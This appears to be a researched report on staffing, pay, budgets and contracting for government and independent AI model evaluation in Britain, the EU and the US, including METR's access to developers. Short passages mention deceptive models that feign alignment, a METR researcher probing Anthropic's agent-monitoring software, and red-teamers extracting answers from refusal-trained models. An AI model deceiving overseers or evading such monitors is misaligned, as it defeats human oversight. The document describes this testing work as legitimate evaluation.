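The EU AI Office generally has to hire citizens of the EU's 27 member countries and pay them on the EU's common scales. When it advertised for technology specialists in 2024, it offered them jobs as contract agents, a category of temporary staff whose pay depends on grade and experience. The EU adds allowances for children and for people who move country, and its staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. These benefits can be worth a lot to a Spanish engineer who moves to Brussels with a family, but they are worth less to a single researcher comparing the job with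 an offer from an AI company. The EU scales also have no equivalent of Britain's technical allowance.

Governments can get round some of these limits through secondments, in which another employer lends them a person for a fixed time. In 2023 the taskforce brought in Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang this way to help design tests of AI's effects on society. They had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology. In 2024 Britain and Canada agreed to set up secondment routes between their institutes. The US centre can also take people on assignment from universities and non-profits, or on loan from other agencies.

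A secondee brings skills the government lacks but may return to an organisation with an interest in the results. The British taskforce applied its department's ordinary rules on conflicts of interest. People who left came under the business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict a civil servant's next job outside government. For a model tester, the sensitive case is a move to a company whose unreleased models they have just examined.

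### British money and turnover

The press has reported UK AISI's funding as both £66 million and £360 million. The first figure is its annual budget. The second, from The New York Times in May 2026, is a total over several years. The newspaper gave no breakdown, but the total includes £240 million that the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists for the institute in research budgets from 2026/27 to 2029/30, an average of £60 million a year. If the £360 million covers everything since 2023, the remaining £120 million would have paid for the first three years at about £40 million a year, which seems plausible for an organisation that started so small.

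In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The newspaper had printed its £360 million total five months earlier, so that figure is not the £240 million plus the new pledge. If that total was right, the new money brings it to £480 million. The government's announcement, as AFP reported it, did not say over what period the money would be spent, so the new annual budget is unclear.

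UK AISI has kept its funding through a reorganisation of government. Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and gave its functions to other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). Pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department* reported that two technology industry groups had warned that splitting up work such as UK AISI's risked slowing momentum. Two weeks after the announcement, a parliamentary committee was still asking where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). At the end of November, UK AISI's website still listed the institute as part of DSIT.

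The institute's leadership changed at about the same time. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, had already moved up to a senior AI post in DSIT, and Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. The new director was Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute.

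Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's new chief strategy officer, had worked there since it was a taskforce and had most recently led its technical research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* biography, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) presented him as a new arrival. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

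None of these leaders left for an AI company. *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (UKTN, 2024) reported a move in the other direction, that of the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute hired in 2024. But senior appointments are a poor guide to turnover among ordinary testers. A young engineer with two years' experience of unreleased models has much to gain from switching employers, and governments rarely announce such departures.

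The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was still recruiting in the autumn. It accepted applications for a red-team post until 30 September, according to its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement. In mid-October it listed eight openings, but at least four, including one for a research director, only invited expressions of interest. These help an employer build a list of candidates and do not guarantee that a job is available. The named vacancies included a senior software engineer for chemical and biological testing and an engineering lead for research on AI's influence on people.

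The workload is also growing. On 30 November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations, and said it would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The extra £120 million may pay for more staff, but recruitment and vetting take time, so the existing testers will probably do much of this work at first.

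### What the American budget buys

Sources put the US centre's annual budget at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, spread over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress gets $15 million by adding half of that loan to the appropriation. News reports generally leave the loan out.

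The think tank has also estimated what a tester costs:

1. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the main federal pay scale, at 2025 rates in Washington.
2. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000.
3. It adds 10% for other overheads, which brings the cost to $385,000.
4. It then adds 10% of that sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing power. The total is about $454,000 per employee.

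Dividing each budget by that total gives the number of people it could support.

| Annual budget | Basis | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress's "limited" centre | 57 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress's "equipped" centre | 185 |

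These are estimates of how many staff the money could pay for, including support staff, not official headcounts. With one support employee for every six technical ones, a staff of 22 would include about 19 technical people. The centre has six teams, so each would have about three of them to cover a subject as large as cyber-attacks or chemical and biological weapons. The computing budget would be less than $700,000 a year.

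The cost model is rough, as the think tank admits. It applies one salary to everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, whom NIST can pay above the ordinary cap under special authorities. It would also leave out people on loan whose salaries another employer pays. The think tank expects most tests to last for many years once built, so that staff could later move on to other work. This seems optimistic because AI models improve quickly, and a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them.

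The $195,200 in the model is almost exactly equal to UK AISI's £145,000 ceiling in dollars, and a senior American researcher could earn more. But the two governments differ in how many people they can pay. The think tank's $84 million would bring the US centre roughly level with UK AISI's annual budget. To match Britain's spending as a share of all government spending, the United States would need about $850 million a year.

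The White House requested $27 million for the centre for 2027, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for expansion, including faster tests of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released models with much stronger hacking abilities in the spring of 2026. In November, more than a month into the new financial year, the centre's allocation was still $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

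The administration could also find the money within NIST's existing budget. NIST's laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leadership can redirect roughly 70% of it. The full $16 million expansion would take about 1.5% of the account. The think tank is arguing for a larger centre, and other NIST programmes would have to give up some funding. But the amounts are small enough that the centre's size seems to depend more on the government's priorities than on what it can afford.

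### The US centre in 2026

The centre had two directors in April 2026. The administration fired the first within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, resigned three months later. Financial Express (2026) reported in August that the Commerce Department did not explain why. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who runs the centre's parent agency, became acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

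By then, the lines of authority had become unclear. According to the report CNA relayed in October, Lutnick had invited two White House officials around April to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior officials who would move to the White House would answer to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If this account is right, the centre gained two outside managers at about the time it was changing directors.

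The halt in publication probably made recruitment harder too. Researchers who accept lower pay often want to publish, since papers help them find their next job and let others check their work. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The Associated Press reported that staff had left but did not say how many.

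In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts and biologists to get in touch and mentioned federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits. By 30 September 2026, when NIST updated the centre's careers page, all six teams were closed to applicants: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The notices had not changed by 19 November.

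The date of the update is weak evidence of when hiring stopped. The update came a day after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, and the page uses the new term throughout, so NIST may only have been changing the wording. NIST gives no reason for the closure. A shortage of money, the lack of a permanent director or uncertainty about who would run the centre would each explain it.

One small entry route remains through the applied systems team, which studies how people use AI in real work. The team takes part in a research associateship programme run by the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

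The cyber team's closure is the most surprising, because Trump's June order had made testing models' hacking abilities a priority. Some of the work may have gone to the National Security Agency and other security agencies, which do much of their hiring out of public view. That would still mean jobs for model testers, but mainly for American citizens who can get a high-level security clearance and don't mind keeping their results secret.

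## What governments buy from outside contractors

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but it also pays outside organisations to write tests, attack models and recruit volunteers for experiments. The European AI Office has bought a three-year testing programme from contractors, and the US centre has paid a biosecurity group for biological evaluations.

Governments use contractors for expertise they need too rarely to keep on staff. A testing body may need a virologist to write and mark questions for only a few weeks a year. Contractors can also start sooner than new employees, who have to go through recruitment and vetting. A government that wants tests no developer has seen can make secrecy a condition of the contract, whereas academics who write a benchmark usually want to publish it.

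### The British taskforce's partners in 2023

By the end of October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partner organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had already tested unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. The Taskforce wanted ARC Evals to assess risks just beyond what current models could do, and planned to involve Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and RAND, a policy research organisation, in this work.

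Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm and another of the taskforce's partners, studied how AI models could help hackers. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex, led the project. Apollo Research worked on the risk of losing human control of AI, including through models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. OpenMined built software to help governments and research organisations work together on AI safety, and the Center for AI Safety put the taskforce in touch with other scientists. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders. The taskforce also named Faculty and Advai, two British AI companies, and Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, as partners, but its two progress reports did not describe their tasks.

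The taskforce bought work from Trail of Bits in a hurry, through three short contracts. DSIT hired the firm for four weeks from 24 July, for £164,700, to develop tests of models' cyber capabilities (DSIT, 2023). In September it paid the firm £88,000 for another two weeks (DSIT, 2023). The third contract, for £406,100, ran from 18 September to 30 October, according to the government's register Contracts Finder (2023). In total, the firm received £658,800 for 12 weeks, or about £55,000 a week. That weekly rate would cover the salaries of about 20 people at UK AISI's current maximum salary, although a firm's fee also has to cover overheads and profit.

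The last contract ended two days before the summit, where the taskforce was due to give ten-minute demonstrations of AI risks. No other company could bid for the contract. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) justified this by stating that, for "technical reasons", only Trail of Bits could supply the services.

### The European Union's tender

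The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models, but it needs tests and testers to do so. In 2025 it invited bids for this work in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9.08 million. The newsletter also relayed a warning from Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who had helped draft the Act, that national governments were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in technology companies.

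The Commission split the tender into six lots, and organisations could bid for each one separately. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, listed their values:

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber-attacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
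| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The five risk lots share a set of tasks, though their scope varies. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a particular harm. For a chemical weapon, it might trace the steps from choosing a substance to making and releasing it, and mark where an AI model's help would matter most. The workshops also produce scenarios and thresholds. A threshold might be the test score above which the office treats an AI model as a serious risk.

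The contractor then uses the risk model to choose tests, fitting existing public ones into it and developing new ones that are private to the Commission. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template so that officials can compare results across models. When the office asks for a more complicated evaluation, such as red-teaming or an uplift study, the contractor helps carry it out. Throughout the contract, it briefs officials on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

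Much of this work is not hands-on testing. The contract lots suit teams of several organisations, because a good red-teamer may not know how someone would obtain the ingredients for a nerve agent, and a chemist who does may never have written a test for a language model.

The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and a method for testing AI agents across many kinds of task. Testing whether an agent can break into a practice server, for example, requires building the server, connecting the model to a command line, recording what it does and checking whether it succeeded. A shared system reduces the risk that differences in scores come from each contractor's software instead of the models.

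### How contractors divide a European lot

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, leads the team that won the CBRN lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists what each organisation contributes:

- FAR.AI brings AI safety research and red-teaming.
- SecureBio assesses biological threats.
- SaferAI works on AI governance and risk modelling.
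- GovAI, a subcontractor, does threat modelling.
- Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor, knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Equistamp, a subcontractor, does evaluation engineering.

A test of whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus might draw on all six contractors. SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights could work out which steps are hardest for a novice. SecureBio could write questions about those steps, Equistamp could build the software that runs them, and FAR.AI could try to get the answers out of a model trained to refuse.

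SecureBio (2026) says that for its part of the work it will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats they miss. It will also build software for running the evaluations and measure how well human experts do on the tests. A model's score of 40% means little by itself, but would be alarming if practising virologists averaged 25%. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US centre, but its announcement did not include the amount.

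If the European CBRN contract is worth the full €1.8 million, the six organisations will share about €600,000 a year. That would cover roughly four people on mid-range UK AISI pay, before any spending on computers or laboratory work. The contract can pay for small teams and specialists' time, but hardly for a large uplift study each year.

Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, leads the sociotechnical work with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. According to Technopolis's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), the project began in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028. Technopolis had previously helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice. FAR.AI also works on the manipulation lot, as a subcontractor for red-teaming.

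### British contracts since 2024

The new British institute bought its early tests through small, separate contracts. In January 2024 DSIT commissioned FutureHouse, a research non-profit in San Francisco, to supply biology tests for models with access to tools (DSIT, 2024). A month later Pattern Labs, an American security company, took on the work described in DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024). The value of work with the same description later rose by 50%, from £195,434 to £293,151 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

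The commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute also had a DSIT contract, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit that also studies animal welfare, wrote sets of test tasks under another, *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024). For all four contracts, the department claimed that only the chosen supplier could do the work.

By the autumn the institute wanted to buy tests in bulk, and it used intermediaries to avoid the delays of ordinary purchasing. DSIT paid Smarter Society, a small British company, to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which the institute needed to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). The department then appointed Capgemini, a large consultancy, to help the institute contract other suppliers with "flexibility and pace" (DSIT, 2025). Both contracts ended on 31 March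 2025, the last day of the government's financial year.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Awarded | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology tests for models with tools | £235,084 | January 2024 | None |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber tests and advice on safeguards | £195,434, probably later £293,151 | February 2024 | None |
| Rethink Priorities | Sets of test tasks | £155,012 | February 2024 | None |
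| Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | £160,750 | March 2024 | None |
| Smarter Society | Administering a fund for evaluations | £2.3 million | October 2024 | Pre-registered suppliers |
| Capgemini | Help with contracting evaluators | £1.875 million | December 2024 | Pre-registered suppliers |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on cyber and autonomy | £5 million | July 2025 | 18 bids |
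| Prolific | Participants for experiments | £5 million | August 2025 | 2 bids |
| SaferAI | Review of risk assessment methods | £63,543 | October 2025 | None |
| RAND Europe | Ways to monitor AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 | December 2025 | Pre-registered suppliers |

These contracts add up to about £15 million over two years, and Rethink Priorities UK and Prolific account for almost two-thirds of that total. The list is incomplete. Stotles, a website that collects tender notices, also lists an award of £210,281 for laboratory studies of whether language models help people with biological work.

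The official notices are hard to search. The titles of the FutureHouse and Prolific notices are just the contract price, and the SaferAI notice is titled "Justification", so a title search for "evaluation" would miss all three. Notices can also appear late, as with the Smarter Society contract, which the department announced almost a year after awarding it.

Rethink Priorities' contracts show how quickly demand grew. The second, awarded to its British arm, was worth 32 times as much as the first. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million, without explaining the difference. In February 2024 the department had claimed that no other supplier could write the tests it wanted. Seventeen months later, 18 organisations bid for broadly similar work. The number of capable suppliers may have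 grown, or the department may have ruled out competition too quickly when it was in a hurry. Some of the 18 may also not have been capable of the work.

DSIT (2025) hired Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, to find and pay study participants. This work has little to do with skill at testing models, but it makes evidence about how AI affects people expensive even when the researchers are already on the payroll. The department expected about 20 uplift studies, each with an average of 200 people working for around four hours, or about 16,000 hours in total. It also planned 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants.

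Governments also pay for parts of an evaluation that don't show in the score. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* sought help calibrating automated graders, which are programs that mark a model's answers. A grader that accepts a plausible but useless recipe will make a model look more dangerous than it is, so chemists or biologists have to check a sample of its marks. DSIT (2025) hired SaferAI to review the institute's methods. DSIT (2026) described RAND Europe's task as developing ways for departments and regulators to track risks as AI enters critical infrastructure.

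Some contracts connected with the institute involve no testing. DSIT planned to pay Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to employ the writers and editors of the International AI Safety Report (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). In June 2026 the department gave Avella Security a short contract for security and programme support so that the institute's work could continue without a break (DSIT, 2026).

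### Grants

The government specifies the work it wants in a contract, whereas for a grant, researchers propose a project and the government decides whether to fund it. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project and closed to applicants in August 2025. DSIT (2025) invited experts worldwide to work on the institute's priority areas or suggest other ideas for making AI safe and secure. At the institute's mid-range pay, £200,000 would employ one researcher for about a year and a half, and £50,000 for less than five months.

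In May 2024, ministers announced the institute's systemic safety grants for research on protecting society from AI's wider effects, such as deepfakes or failures in finance. This research is less closely tied to testing particular models. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a larger scheme for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

### Who can win a contract

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, thought AI safety groups were missing out. He complained that the same consultants kept winning AI tenders because they knew the paperwork, although most knew little about the issues. By his rule of thumb, an organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner, one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and one that has more than 50 and has operated for three years can bid by itself. Every bidder needs at least one substantial earlier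 project. These are his estimates, not the Commission's rules, and his company stands to gain if more groups bid, although he offered free help this time.

The results only partly support him. A team led by AI safety specialists won the CBRN lot, but the sociotechnical lot went to an established consultancy that already worked for the AI Office. In Britain, small or medium-sized enterprises submitted 13 of the 18 bids for the cyber and autonomy contract, and one of them won. However, that category usually includes organisations with up to 249 employees, so these figures are weak evidence about the chances of a six-person research group.

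The requirement for past work is hard on new groups, which can't get a first contract without having done something similar. Early British contracts may have helped some groups meet it, because those the taskforce picked without competition could cite the work in later bids. Rethink Priorities had one such contract before it won £5 million in an open competition. The department gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value (wider benefits such as local jobs or training) 10%. A strong technical team could therefore beat a cheaper one if it described its strengths well in its bid.

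Security rules add to the cost. In January 2025 DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) set out a plan for a list of approved research suppliers, worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. The department wanted suppliers for nine areas, including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, red-teaming, persuasion and autonomous systems. Suppliers would need to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed security certificate, and follow a security plan for sensitive official documents. A consultancy with other government clients probably has all this in place, while a small group may have to buy new equipment and change how its staff share files. Classified work is even harder to take on because it requires security clearances.

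Public contracts commonly require professional indemnity insurance, which covers a client's losses from a contractor's mistakes. A small non-profit might have trouble finding an affordable policy for work on biological weapons. Each of the EU's risk lots also includes regular briefings for three years, which can take up a good part of one person's time in a group of six.

Deadlines favour experienced bidders too. Bids for the EU tender were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). SamuelK's seminar for newcomers, where they could also look for partners, took place only a week earlier. Subcontracting is often the most realistic option for a small group. The lead organisation deals with the Commission and most of the paperwork, while the subcontractor supplies expertise. But the smaller group gives up some control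 over the work and depends on the lead organisation to win the next contract.

### Contracts and steady jobs

Testers on UK AISI's staff have steady jobs, but contractors have work only until their contract ends. Trail of Bits' second contract lasted two weeks, which is too short to justify hiring anybody. A security firm can assign existing staff and move them to another client afterwards, but a small research group with no other clients would have to find money for salaries elsewhere. The EU's three-year contracts are more useful for creating jobs, though the sums are small once divided among several organisations.

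When a short contract ends, somebody still has to maintain the tests, because models improve, software changes and questions leak. If the people who built a test have moved on, the institute's own staff must understand it well enough to repair it. They also need enough expertise to specify the work and notice when a contractor has done it badly. An institute that buys tests therefore still needs some testers of its own.

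A contractor that writes private tests for the Commission can't build its reputation by publishing the questions, and it may not be able to sell them to anyone else. These limits matter less to a consultancy than to a research group whose members need to publish papers. Such a group may also need philanthropic grants or fees from AI companies to keep its staff between government contracts.

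## Independent evaluators: who pays them, what access they get and how many there are

METR, the best-known tester of frontier models outside government, is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and, for some projects, access to non-public models and records. Other independent evaluators combine donations, government contracts and fees from developers. Any independent evaluator needs the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model.

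### The main organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR is best known for a chart showing the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. It now says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents.

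| Organisation | Legal form | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Tests of AI agents; risk assessments of whole companies |
| Apollo Research | Non-profit (as of January 2026) | Tests for deception |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Tests of biological risk |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit | Safety research; red-teaming of safeguards |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Tests that examine a model's internal workings |
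| Irregular | Company | Cyber and security tests |
| AVERI | Non-profit | Promotes auditing and works on how to do it |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-profit evaluators generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. It is hard to find out who paid for a particular test because the contracts are usually confidential. Government money is easier to trace. For example, FAR.AI and SecureBio share a European testing contract, and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, sold cyber tests to the British government.

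*Frontier AI Auditing* is the fullest public account of this market, but many of its nearly 50 authors would gain if the market grew. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, and others work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

### How many specialists there are

Brundage and colleagues estimate from public staff figures that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, counting government institutes. They put METR at 21 to 50 people, Apollo Research at 15 to 20 and UK AISI at more than 100 technical staff, and note that the US centre has far fewer resources. If the US centre has the 22 to 33 people its budget could support, the four organisations together employ roughly 160 to 200. The rest of the "few hundred" must work at organisations for which Brundage and colleagues give no figures, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the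 size of the field.

It also leaves out developers' own testers and academics for whom evaluating models is only part of their work. About half or more of the people in the four organisations work for the British government. METR and Apollo Research, two of the leading independent evaluators, have perhaps 50 or 60 people between them.

METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February that it was "investing heavily in hiring". Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that it had hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs and recruited operations and policy staff. The former contractors may now give METR more of their time, but hiring them did not increase the number of people in the field.

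In April, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person organisation. In November, METR's website listed 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team, so it had grown a little but was still much smaller than the British institute.

Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree, especially as pay at AI companies soared. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $454,000 a year for an American government tester, that would support 40 people for almost four years. METR's staff probably cost more, because it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Even so, if METR keeps growing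 slowly, a shortage of suitable people is a more likely reason than a shortage of money.

### Who pays, and what they might want

Payment by the developer creates the most obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to keep the client happy, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit could have put both payments at risk.

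Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An evaluator would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit and at least ten to stay within a 10% limit. Few evaluators could find that many among frontier developers alone. They could take on other customers, but that would take up the time of people who are already scarce.

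Donations free an evaluator from needing developers' fees, but its independence also depends on who the donors are. Barnes once said that METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as senior decision-makers were excluded and the money made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. The change is sensible because many of those employees own shares whose value could fall after a bad report.

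METR's supporters include several large foundations and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. People who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more willing to fund an evaluator that finds alarming results. Having many donors makes it easier for an evaluator to disappoint one of them.

Government contracts avoid both problems but give officials influence over what gets tested. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors and gets a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. An evaluator that receives support from the institute might hesitate to criticise its tests.

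Free model use is also worth money. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and an agent working for hours can use a great many. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, including access that several companies gave it for research when it was not evaluating a particular model.

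Somebody other than the developer could pay for evaluations. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or business customers in high-risk sectors. Insurers would want an accurate result because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and did not recommend one.

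### What evaluators can see

Most evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send a model prompts and read its answers, as any customer can. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to different next words. With white-box access, an evaluator can examine the whole model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Evaluators may also want other things, such as training data, internal documents and a version of the model without safeguards.

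Brundage and colleagues found in a January 2026 review of the field that even evaluators with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch. Companies allowed evaluators to send only a small number of prompts. Models changed halfway through a test, and some faults appeared only after hours of running. Companies also sometimes substituted a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

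Early on, METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had tried out pre-deployment evaluations with OpenAI, Anthropic and others but did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. By late 2025 it planned to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

METR carried out the first of these assessments in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used the models. METR looked at what the models could do, whether they might attempt something harmful and whether the companies' monitoring would catch it. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for a few weeks, trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

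From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company provided data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project began well before the company's pledge on embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

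Access on this scale also requires good security. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A group of six would find it hard to restrict access this way, because almost everyone might need to work on the same project.

### Does access make METR dependent?

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. But a developer that dislikes METR's findings can withhold models, data and tokens for later assessments.

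Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave the evaluator. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared office hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

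METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relied on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity. If a company can leave quietly, readers can't tell whether its absence from a report means anything.

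The autumn project showed another way a company can exert influence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR said the cuts included most of the evidence that had been most useful in reaching its conclusions. McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" in forming those conclusions. He accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, even if nobody at Anthropic tried to change its conclusions.

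Still, depending on a company for access is less dangerous than depending on it for fees. An evaluator that loses a paying client may have to lay off staff, whereas METR's donors would keep paying its researchers if Anthropic ended their access. METR also works with several developers, so no single company can end all its privileged access. In the spring it sent participants a draft of its report one week before publication and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It then made small changes to improve accuracy or add information. A company that cut off a respected evaluator after a critical report might draw more attention to the criticism.

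METR can do some of its work without anyone's permission. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of publicly available models to study skills that could speed up AI research.

However, public models are a poor guide to what happens inside a company. Infobae reported that Anthropic's documentation for a released model, Haiku 5.5, put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9 times because it included models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in thezvi, argues that the internal results rule out the view that the rate of progress has not changed apart from one jump, though someone who looked only at public models could still defend it.

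Gyges is right that METR depends on developers, but the essay's flat "No" goes too far. METR refuses fees, which limits what a company can threaten it with. It would need a legal right of access, like the European AI Office's, to remove the threat altogether.

### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators can report "we found no serious problem" after either a three-week test through a customer's interface or a long investigation inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much trust such a statement deserves.

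| Level | Typical length | Access | What it could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus a few company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Gray-box access, extensive documents and staff interviews | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of favourable results | $1 million or more |
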